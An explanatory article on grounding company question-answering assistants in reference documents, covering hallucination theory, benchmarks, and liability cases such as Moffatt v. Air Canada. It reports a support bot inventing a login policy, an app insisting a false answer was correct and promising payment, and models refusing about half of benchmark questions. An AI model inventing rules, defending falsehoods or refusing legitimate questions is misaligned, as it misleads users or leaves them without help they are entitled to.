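# Content-Grounded Dialogue for Company Question Answering

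## What is content-grounded dialogue, and why do companies want it?

Content-grounded dialogue is a multi-turn conversation in which every answer must be based on a reference text, called the grounding document. Companies use it to answer questions from staff and customers about benefits, policies and products. A large language model ("the model" from here on) writes the answers. It is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, so it will answer a question about sick pay fluently whether or not it has ever processed that company's sick-pay rules. The grounding document, which may be a benefits page, a travel policy or a product manual, supplies the company's information, and the assistant (the model together with its documents, instructions and checks) must answer from it.

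Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, a paper mostly from IBM Research, begin with the human resources (HR) department of a large multinational. The department spends much of its time answering questions from staff and would like a model to take over some of them. But models produce false statements that sound right, and the company may be liable for false statements about benefits. The researchers note that the same need arises when a company launches a new product. The company has documentation on the first day, but no past conversations from which a support system might learn how people ask about the product and what a good reply looks like.

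The paper's example is an employee who is injured, cannot return to work, has just applied for short-term disability and asks how long it lasts. One model answers 26 weeks within a one-year period, with a manager's approval. Another answers 13 weeks. A third answers one month, renewable every four months. All three sound like confident statements of benefits policy, but none agrees with the relevant part of the benefits document. The paper doesn't give the correct answer, so the reader, like the employee, would have to open the document to find it.

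Each of these models had the reference document in its prompt, the text that a model receives and continues. Giving these models the document was therefore not enough to keep their answers faithful to it. Such answers are usually called hallucinations, a term that covers both false statements and statements that the document does not support. Ashktorab and colleagues use it in both senses, but the disability answers count as hallucinations because they depart from the document.

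### Why companies want it

Companies were automating answers to staff questions before models could write the replies. IBM launched its HR chatbot, AskHR, in 2017, and at first it replied to employees' typed questions with answers prepared in advance. According to IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise*, AskHR handled more than 11.5 million interactions in 2024 and passed only 6% of them to an HR specialist. These figures come from IBM, which sells the software. They also don't show how many questions AskHR answered correctly, because an employee who believes a wrong answer stops asking too.

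A system that uses prepared answers cannot invent one, but its answers can go out of date, and they only cover questions that somebody foresaw. A model can respond to any question in any wording, but it may invent a rule. Grounding is an attempt to keep the model's coverage while preventing invented answers. IBM Research's project page *Foundation Models for Conversation* describes the aim roughly as anchoring replies in dependable company content, which may include approved documents, flow charts and decision trees, and keeping the replies faithful to that content.

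Pressure also comes from staff. *HR turns to AI for benefits education as employees do the same* (Tilo, 2026) reports a survey of more than 300 HR professionals in which 57% already used AI in education or training about benefits. It also cites research by the insurer The Hartford, which found that 17% of employees had used AI to help with benefits decisions during open enrolment, the period when US employees choose their cover for the coming year. An employee who asks a general-purpose chatbot gets an answer that isn't based on their plan document, unless they paste it in. If a company offers no assistant of its own, its staff can still get AI answers about benefits, but the company has no say over which text those answers come from.

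### What a conversation adds to a single question

Two people can produce example conversations by playing the employee and the support agent. In one scenario from Ashktorab and colleagues, a new employee asks what the company covers for working from home, such as internet costs or an ergonomic chair. A search engine could handle "Does the company pay for home internet?" but not the follow-up "And a chair?", which means nothing without the turn before it.

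*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions non-standalone. In its example, a user asks who runs Apple, gets the name, and then types "its address?". The system has to turn those two words into a full question about Apple's address before it can search. For the paper, people wrote 110 conversations with a live question-answering system, correcting its output as they went. The conversations averaged 7.7 turns and each drew on about 17 different passages, so the text that supports the first answer seldom supports all the later ones. Search therefore worked less well after the first turn. With the best search method tested, and with follow-ups rewritten as full questions, the top five results contained on average 89% of the relevant passages at the first turn and 47% at later turns.

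People also ask for clarification when they do not understand or do not accept an answer, and they leave out details. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test based on these habits, adding web pages from banks and telecom companies to represent the chatbots that businesses deploy. An underspecified question lacks a detail that the assistant needs to choose between possible answers ("what is the fee?", when there are four accounts), and the right response is to ask for the detail or set out the options. The models tested mostly picked one plausible reading of the question and answered that.

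A question is unanswerable if the available documents do not answer it. The right response is then abstention, which means saying that the answer is not available. In one of the HR conversations in the IBM paper, an employee asks how many days of maternity leave they get. The document is a guide to the paperwork and benefits that follow a birth or adoption, and it does not say how many days of leave employees get. The reference answer that the researchers agreed on is that the agent does not know and the employee should speak to their manager.

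### Faithful, correct, complete

Faithfulness is the degree to which the grounding document supports the claims in an answer. *MAM-AI* (2026), which concerns an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, distinguishes answers that contradict the document from answers that add claims it does not support. Leaving something out or declining to answer may be unhelpful, but neither is unfaithful, because neither makes an unsupported claim.

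An answer is correct if it is true of the company's actual policy or product. A true answer can still be unfaithful. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives the example of a model that was asked where the band One Direction is from and answered London, then added Mullingar. According to the paper, the addition is true, but nothing in the passages given to the model supported it.

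Completeness is whether the answer includes everything in the document that the question calls for.

Suppose a company pays up to $400 towards a desk chair for staff who work from home. Last year the limit was $250, and the page with that limit is still on the intranet. An employee asks what the limit is.

| Page supplied to the assistant | Answer | Faithful to the page? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
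| Current page ($400) | $400 | Yes | Yes |
| Last year's page ($250) | $250 | Yes | No |
| Last year's page ($250) | $400 | No | Yes |
| Current page ($400) | $600 | No | No |

When people worry about hallucination, they usually have the $600 answer in mind. The $250 answer is harder to catch because it matches its source. If an assistant has the old page and still answers $400, the answer is correct, either by luck or because the new figure was somewhere in its training text. But nobody can trace that answer to a source, and the company has no reason to expect the assistant to be right next time.

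If the current page also says that staff must claim within 60 days of buying the chair, the answer "Up to $400" is still faithful and correct, but it is incomplete, because an employee who claims on day 70 gets nothing.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, sort answers into the same four combinations. One set of annotators compared each sentence of an answer with its documents, and a separate annotator then judged whether the sentence was true, using web searches and other references. In their example, a document gives 1949 as the year the novel *1984* was published, and the answer gives 1949 as the year Orwell wrote it. They count the answer as wrong because he wrote it in 1948, and they attribute the error to overreliance on a source that is accurate but misleading. A strict reader could equally call the answer unfaithful, because writing a book and publishing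 it are different events.

Their remedy is to train models to weigh the document against what they already know. This makes sense for questions about novels, but it helps much less with company policy, where the model usually has no independent knowledge to weigh. It may well have learned when Orwell finished his book, but not what one employer pays for chairs. If the page is out of date, someone at the company has to replace it.

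Even careful evaluations can blur the difference between being faithful to a document and being correct. Ashktorab and colleagues score answers with six yes/no questions on faithfulness, accuracy and completeness. They judge accuracy against a reference answer that three of them agreed on after reading the same document, so an answer that repeated an obsolete rule from that document would pass as accurate.

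### Supplying documents and fine-tuning

A company can get grounded behaviour either by giving the model the relevant text with each question or by training it further to handle such text better.

Supplying the text can be as simple as putting a one-page policy in the prompt. With thousands of pages, the system has to search first and give the model only the passages that look relevant. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls RAG the default for companies whose questions concern documents that the model's vendor did not train on. It also warns that if the search returns the wrong passage, the model will quote that passage faithfully, which is relevant to the chair example.

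In a small test reported in *Orbit AI*, Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026) invented a software team's workspace and asked Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, 80 questions about it. The model scored 23% without documents and 60% with them. Most of the 23% came from 16 questions that had no answer in the workspace, where the model earned full marks by declining to answer. Without documents, it got almost nothing else right. When it could also use the team's task list and chat messages, it scored 86%, because many of the answers had never been in a document.

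Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on examples of one task, which changes the numerical weights that determine its output. For grounded dialogue, each example consists of a document, a conversation so far and a good next reply. The model should learn from thousands of these examples to answer from the document and to say when the document has no answer. Fine-tuning is a poor way to store the chair allowance, because the company would have to retrain the model whenever the figure changed. If the model is given the document with each question, someone only has to edit the document.

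Researchers disagree about how much companies need fine-tuning. Ashktorab and colleagues write that models "must be fine-tuned" for HR work, and in their experiment, people edit a model's draft replies to make the training examples. In *EvidenT*, Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for Bloomberg staff without fine-tuning. They argue that companies often lack the large sets of examples fine-tuning requires, and that fine-tuned models still hallucinate when the search results are weak. In their system, the model copies out passages, a program checks the copies against the source documents, and the model writes an answer only after that check.

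The claim that models "must" be fine-tuned looks too strong for the evidence. The disability example shows models failing even when given the document, but it doesn't show that only fine-tuning can fix this. The one base model that the IBM paper names, Flan-T5-XXL, also dates from 2022.

A company can also combine fine-tuning with retrieval. Liu, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *ChatQA*, fine-tuned models for conversational question answering and also gave them retrieved documents. The largest model in their first version was built on a weaker base model than GPT-4 but scored about the same as GPT-4 on ten sets of test questions (54.1 against 53.9). *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) offers small fine-tuned add-ons for an IBM model, each of which handles one part of the job. One rewrites a follow-up as a full question, another judges whether the retrieved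 passages contain an answer, and another scores the finished reply for hallucination.

### Staff and customers

Ashktorab and colleagues use "HR support" and "customer support" interchangeably. This is reasonable for collecting example conversations, since in both cases somebody asks an agent about a document, but it is less reasonable for deciding how much error a company can tolerate.

Employees ask about health cover, leave and pay, and they may act on the answers at a difficult time in their lives. The IBM researchers call wrong answers about health or life insurance "unethical and dangerous". Customers mostly ask about prices, refunds and how a product works. Less money is often at stake, but customers may hold the company to its answer, as a passenger did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* after the airline's chatbot misdescribed its bereavement fares.

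The larger difference is that employees can check answers more easily than customers can. An employee can usually open the policy, and the Bloomberg team built their assistant around that. In a month-long pilot, 55 staff asked an earlier version about 4,000 questions and often got unsupported claims and citations that were wrong or impossible to trace. The later version highlights the exact words in the source document that support each part of an answer, and readers can reach them in one click. More than 200 staff later used it, and their thumbs-up ratings were 28% higher, in relative terms, than for the plain RAG system, although Kabra and colleagues warn that other changes may have contributed. A customer can follow a link to a public page, but cannot open an internal manual or easily tell whether the page is current.

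Employees can also ask a colleague in HR, if the company makes one available. In 2018 IBM closed its HR phone line and email address to all employees, because staff who could still call or write had no reason to use its chatbot, AskHR. The net promoter score, a measure of satisfaction from −100 to +100, fell to −35 before recovering to +74. Employees who doubt an answer from AskHR can still reach HR specialists, but they now do so through AskHR.

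## Why does a language model invent company policies?

In April 2025, programmers who used Cursor, an AI code editor made by Anysphere, found that opening it on one machine logged them out on another. One of them asked customer support why. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that a bot named "Sam" replied by email, describing the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the policy as "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such policy.

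The user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, and other customers reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". The company confirmed that customers could use Cursor on several machines, as CX Network reports, and traced the logouts to a bug in how the software managed sessions. Truell also said that Cursor would label AI replies in its support email. The company continued to use automated support. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that, according to Cursor's chief executive, an internal AI help desk handled 80% of employees' support tickets.

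The press did not report which documents the bot could use. It may have had none, or it may have searched Cursor's documentation and found nothing about device limits. It may even have had a page that answered the question and given a different answer. Each of these problems would need a different fix. The documentation might not have helped much anyway, because companies seldom write down rules they don't have, and no help page would have covered a bug that had just appeared. The bot should probably have replied that support didn't know and would find out.

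### The missing facts

A model learns from text collected up to a fixed date, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains. A company's sick-pay rules are usually on its intranet, so they aren't in that text, and a product launched last week is too new to be in it. If a company publishes its terms, it may have changed them after the text was collected, and the model may have learned the old version, or several versions with nothing to mark the current one.

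The model has learned from many other companies' policies. If an employee asks what their employer pays towards a desk chair, it can give a sum in the right range and a believable deadline for claims. The one-device rule looks like it was made up in the same way. The blog post *A Lesson on the risks of AI chatbots* gives Microsoft Office and Netflix as examples of products that restrict devices, so a customer had no particular reason to doubt that Cursor did too.

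This explains what the model invents but not why it invents anything, since it could also produce the words "I don't know."

### Why pretraining leads to errors

The most discussed explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and survive later training because of how developers grade models. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*. The researchers use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, whether or not the model had a document to work from.

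Their first result links generating statements to judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The task is to say which are valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier here, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count a statement as valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is then:

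err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is its misclassification rate on the "is it valid?" test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability those statements have in the training distribution. The theorem assumes a finite set of plausible statements, each either valid or an error, and a training distribution with no errors. It assumes nothing about the model's architecture.

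The factor of two comes from the threshold. A false statement above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with more than twice that probability, over 1/|E|. Valid statements below the threshold cause errors less directly. The model gives them a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. If they are more common than that in the training distribution, a calibrated model must still place a matching amount of probability below the threshold, and the excess can only go to errors.

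A model will generate errors wherever it cannot tell valid statements from false ones. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. If someone's birthday is absent from the training text, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

A further theorem, which extends Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, puts a number on this for what the researchers call arbitrary facts. Each question has a single correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the answers to other questions. There is only one way to write it, and abstaining also counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99% over the random facts and training examples,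 any training method produces a model for which:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays).

Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many never appeared. The statistical idea, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues summarise their result this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of all birthday facts wrong. The exact bound is lower, at about 19% for a perfectly calibrated model with a billion training examples and about 8% with a million.

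A company's private rules are among the facts that never appeared in the training data, but the theorem gives no error rate for them because it assumes that questions come from the same distribution as that data. Staff questions to an HR assistant don't, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when that assumption fails. Company rules also aren't arbitrary in the theorem's sense, since allowances tend to be round numbers and leave tends to come in a few standard lengths. A model can therefore guess a chair allowance more successfully than a birthday, but its wrong guesses about the allowance are also harder to spot.

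The theorem allows a model to avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything. Such a model would be very badly calibrated, so δ would be large and the bound would not imply any errors. The researchers therefore say hallucination is inevitable only in models that have had no training beyond pretraining. The assistants that companies deploy have had extensive further training, much of it intended to reduce false answers, so their guessing needs another explanation.

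### Why grading rewards a guess

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and none if it abstains, so guessing is better whenever the guess has some chance of being right. For example, if a model assigns equal probability to chair allowances of $250, $300, $400 and $500, it scores a quarter of a point on average by picking one.

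Now suppose a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering becomes p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2; the *Nature* version has 3.) The chair guess now averages 0.25 − 0.75 × 3, or −2 points, so abstaining is much better. A model with an 80% chance of being right should still answer, because its average score would be +0.2. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same average score.

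*Why RAGs Hallucinate (2026)* uses the same arithmetic to score assistants that search a company's knowledge base. A wrong answer loses 4 points, so an assistant should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. The size of the penalty is a judgement about harm, and an HR department might reasonably set it far higher for questions about health cover than for questions about office chairs.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The scores in the lower half of this table are calculated from the percentages they reported.

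| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| Declined | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score if errors cost 1 point | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score if errors cost 3 points | −46.4 | −209.8 |

The model that gave false answers to three out of four questions ranks higher when only accuracy is measured. OpenAI notes in its summary of the research that some questions have no available answer, no matter how capable the model is, so better models won't entirely remove the incentive to guess.

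The researchers then tried a simple remedy on four leading models of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the question included the scoring rule, which deducted a point for each error, the remedy raised every model's score.

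Telling a model the penalty was not enough to make it cautious, though. Without a consistency check, all four models scored below zero when each error deducted 3 or 9 points, so each would have done better by declining every question.

### Objections

The experiment shows how accuracy scores can put a developer off a useful remedy, but not that such scores caused the guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the argument about incentives but notes that new scoring rules change training directly only where a benchmark is also used as training data. The argument is also weaker for open questions than for multiple choice, where a random answer always has some chance of being right. Guessing on an open question improves the score only if the model has some information to guess from. With company policy it usually does, because other employers' rules are a rough guide.

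Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation altogether. They argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer continues text from statistical associations between words, must always produce some continuation, and cannot detect internally when it lacks a fact. Better grading could change how often it produces the words "I don't know", but it would produce them as one more pattern, with no sound basis for choosing when. They propose an external checker that compares each claim with a structured set of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails.

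Rewards can't supply a missing fact, so a company that wants correct answers about its own policies has to give the model that information. But a model does seem to have some basis for choosing when to abstain. In the *Nature* experiments, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of questions right and 76.7% wrong when told to make its best guess. Without that instruction, it declined most questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. It lost about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. Random abstention would have cut right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so the model must be able to distinguish, imperfectly, the questions it can answer from the ones it can't.

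Another objection is that AI companies have no financial incentive to fix the problem, a view that Tangermann's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* attributes to Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield. This is plausible for consumer chatbots, because users may switch to a rival that always has an answer. It is less convincing when the customer is a business, which pays for the consequences of an invented refund rule and may prefer a supplier whose model declines to answer more often.

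### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* measures guessing with 6,000 questions in six subject areas. The model gets no documents, so the results describe models answering from memory, not grounded assistants. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question.

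A year later, the leading models differ widely. In November 2026 the firm reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its late October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates cover only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Each rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a rate of 59% means that it answers about 24 of the remaining 40 wrongly and declines about 16. At 4%, it answers fewer than 2 wrongly.

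The choice of denominator can change a hallucination rate considerably. *KGHaluBench (2026)* tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which each matched the reference descriptions on 38.8% of questions. Llama hallucinated on 30% of all questions and Gemma on 59%. By Artificial Analysis's method, the rates would be 49% and 96%. Developers' own figures need the same care. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. Neither figure is comparable with Gemma's 59% unless the questions and the denominator are the same.

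The Artificial Analysis denominator is the relevant one for an assistant without documents. The model can answer almost no questions about a private policy, so it matters whether it declines or invents an answer. The exact percentages may not carry over, since a model may decline more readily when asked about "our" parental leave than about an obscure point of law.

A closer parallel is a question about something that doesn't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe. Models made up an answer 33.6% of the time even though they were explicitly allowed to answer "NA", with rates from 0.5% to 92% across models.

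A low hallucination rate isn't enough either. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in Artificial Analysis results from about September 2026. This very small model is unlikely to have stored many of the answers, and it must have declined almost every question it didn't answer correctly. Larger models can also decline too often for some purposes. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each refused about half the questions in *KGHaluBench*. An HR assistant that refused this often would invent few rules, but staff would soon stop using it.

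### Why not train the facts in?

Fine-tuning could teach the model the company rules it never received, but the company would have to retrain it whenever a rule changed, as with the chair allowance. Each time, someone would have to turn the new rule into training examples, pay for the training and test the result.

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also damage what the model had already learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2, a Google model now long out of date. They sorted factual questions by how reliably the model answered them before fine-tuning, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly in many attempts. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning examples.

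The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. The unknown facts did little harm if training stopped early, before the model had learned most of them. If training continued until the model had learned them all, it began to get other things wrong. After fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best beforehand when training stopped early, and 55.8% when training ran to the end. A company that wants its rules in the model's weights has to train to the end, because a model whose training stops early won't have learned most of them.

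Later work has reproduced the effect and found ways to limit it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned newer open models of up to 8 billion parameters on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts left out of the training fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. It stayed stable when they removed the unknown facts, so the loss came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

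Interference between similar names seems to be the main cause. When the researchers taught a model that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it started to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random codes instead of names, a million new facts did almost no damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs (2025)* reviews earlier research that found a related effect, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. These studies didn't test company policies, but policies may be prone to the same interference, because one employer's parental-leave rule closely resembles another's and a new product often has nearly the same name as the old one.

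The best remedy Kaplan and colleagues tested is self-distillation, which penalises the model during fine-tuning when its outputs drift from those of an earlier copy. It cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The 2024 result is therefore no longer a good reason to say that companies can't safely teach a model new facts. The stronger reason against fine-tuning is that a company would have to retrain the model every time a policy changed.

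## Who is liable when a company's assistant is wrong?

Courts have decided very few cases about wrong answers from a company's own assistant. In the best-known case, a Canadian airline lost a small claim over a fare. Most other decisions concern general-purpose AI products, and the people who sued were not customers asking a company about its own rules. Grounding may help a company defend itself if the person suing has to show that the company was careless. Otherwise, it helps mainly by making false answers rarer.

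### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", according to a screenshot quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the airline's site, which ruled out applications after travel was complete.

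Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day for $794.98 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars) and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the call covered applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but it still refused the refund.

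Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, as a service provider dealing with a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's advice contradicted the policy on the linked page |
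| Air Canada made the statement negligently | The airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | Customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare |

Rivers found Air Canada negligent on very little evidence about the chatbot, without examining how the airline had built or tested it. In effect, he relied on the chatbot's wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

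Air Canada also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never supplied them, so Rivers found that defence unproven. His decision leaves open whether a suitable contract term could protect a company that submitted it as evidence.

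Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what he calculated the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. Rivers made two arithmetic errors, each of which reduced the damages by $10. By the decision's itemised figures, Moffatt paid $1,640.36 and should have paid $969.48, so the damages should have been $670.88.

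The case is a small-claims ruling that other courts do not have to follow. It also doesn't show that a language model made a mistake, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline's plan to "update the chatbot" would fit an error in a prepared reply. The chatbot may only have repeated a rule it was given, rather than inventing one as Cursor's support bot did. Rivers's reasoning would apply either way, because he treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own.

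### Google's AI Overviews

The Munich Regional Court's judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), concerns people whom an AI answer described, rather than people who relied on one. Google's AI Overviews are model-written summaries shown with its search results. Two related German publishing companies complained about the overviews that appeared when someone searched for "Verlagshaus24", one company's online shop, together with the German word for a scam, which Google's own autocomplete suggested.

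One overview began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices, alleging subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes. Another also alleged bills for phone calls that never took place. Both linked the publishers to unrelated companies and cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers. In the terms used for company assistants, these answers were unfaithful to their sources.

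German courts had usually treated search engines as only indirectly involved in what the linked pages said, so Google had to act only after someone told it about an obvious violation. The Munich court instead held Google directly liable, which Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the unusual part of the ruling. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they evaluated the search results and presented them in new words under their own headings. Google had also chosen to offer the feature, and only Google could influence its algorithms. As PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains, the court put most weight on claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The publishers could not have sued the owners of those pages, who had never made the claims. If Google only had to remove obvious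 violations, the publishers might have had no remedy against anyone.

Google's lawyers argued that users could check the links and knew that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker usually remains liable even if further research could disprove the statement. It relied on a rule from German press law that protects people against false headlines even if the article inside the paper corrects them. An overview gave a complete answer with no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to open every link.

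Lucas (2026) concludes in *What the Munich Google ruling means for insurers* that disclaimers don't work. That goes further than the judgment, because the court found no warning in the text of the overviews, and Google was relying on what it thought users already knew. A clear warning beside the answer would be a stronger defence, although the court's point about further research would still count against it.

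The court ordered Google to stop making most of the contested statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers lost on two statements, one of which was that they worked with a debt collection agency. That statement was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. They had not asked for damages, which usually require fault under German law. The order to stop did not require fault, so the ruling doesn't mean that a company must pay damages for every false answer, however careful it was.

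The ruling is also preliminary. Google announced an appeal on 12 June, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), and no result had been reported by early December. In early June, a Berlin court took the opposite view in a case involving trademark and unfair competition claims. It treated AI Overviews as a new way to display search results, according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* explains that the Berlin judges thought users understood the overviews as summaries of other people's websites.

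The Berlin reasoning would be hard to apply to an HR or customer support assistant. An airline that summarises its own refund policy isn't passing on somebody else's information, so Rivers could settle the question in a paragraph. Lucas argues that the Munich court's reasoning extends to insurers' chatbots, and he is probably right that an insurer would be responsible for what its chatbot told people. But a customer given wrong information about their cover would usually want compensation for a loss, as Moffatt did, and the Munich case involved no such claim. The Munich ruling matters more directly for assistants that comment on other businesses, for example by comparing a product with a competitor's.

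### Cases that AI companies have won

A Chinese case had the opposite outcome. In June 2025, a man asked a general-purpose AI app about admission to a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, its replies maintained that the information was correct and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The replies acknowledged the mistake only after he supplied information from the university's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to *AI“承诺”生成内容有误将赔偿* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report whose title refers to the AI's promise to pay.

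The court dismissed the claim. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, and the court did not treat the app's promise as the company's either. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the judges classed the answer as a service, not a product, so the user had to show both fault and harm, and he showed neither. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the company had taken reasonable care by warning users about errors and using accuracy measures common in the industry. *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (2026), a later newspaper report, notes that neither side appealed.

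In an interview for Huanqiu's *全国首例AI“幻觉”侵权案 为何这么判*, the presiding judge explained that current models inevitably make some mistakes, but that this doesn't excuse a provider that fails in its duties of care. Whether AI output counts as the provider's own declaration depends on the circumstances, and she thought that it did not in this question-and-answer exchange. The Hangzhou company neither ran the university nor wrote its admission rules. A court might well decide differently if an airline's assistant promised a refund on that airline's tickets, because the airline can grant the refund and the customer has good reason to think that the assistant's promise is the airline's own.

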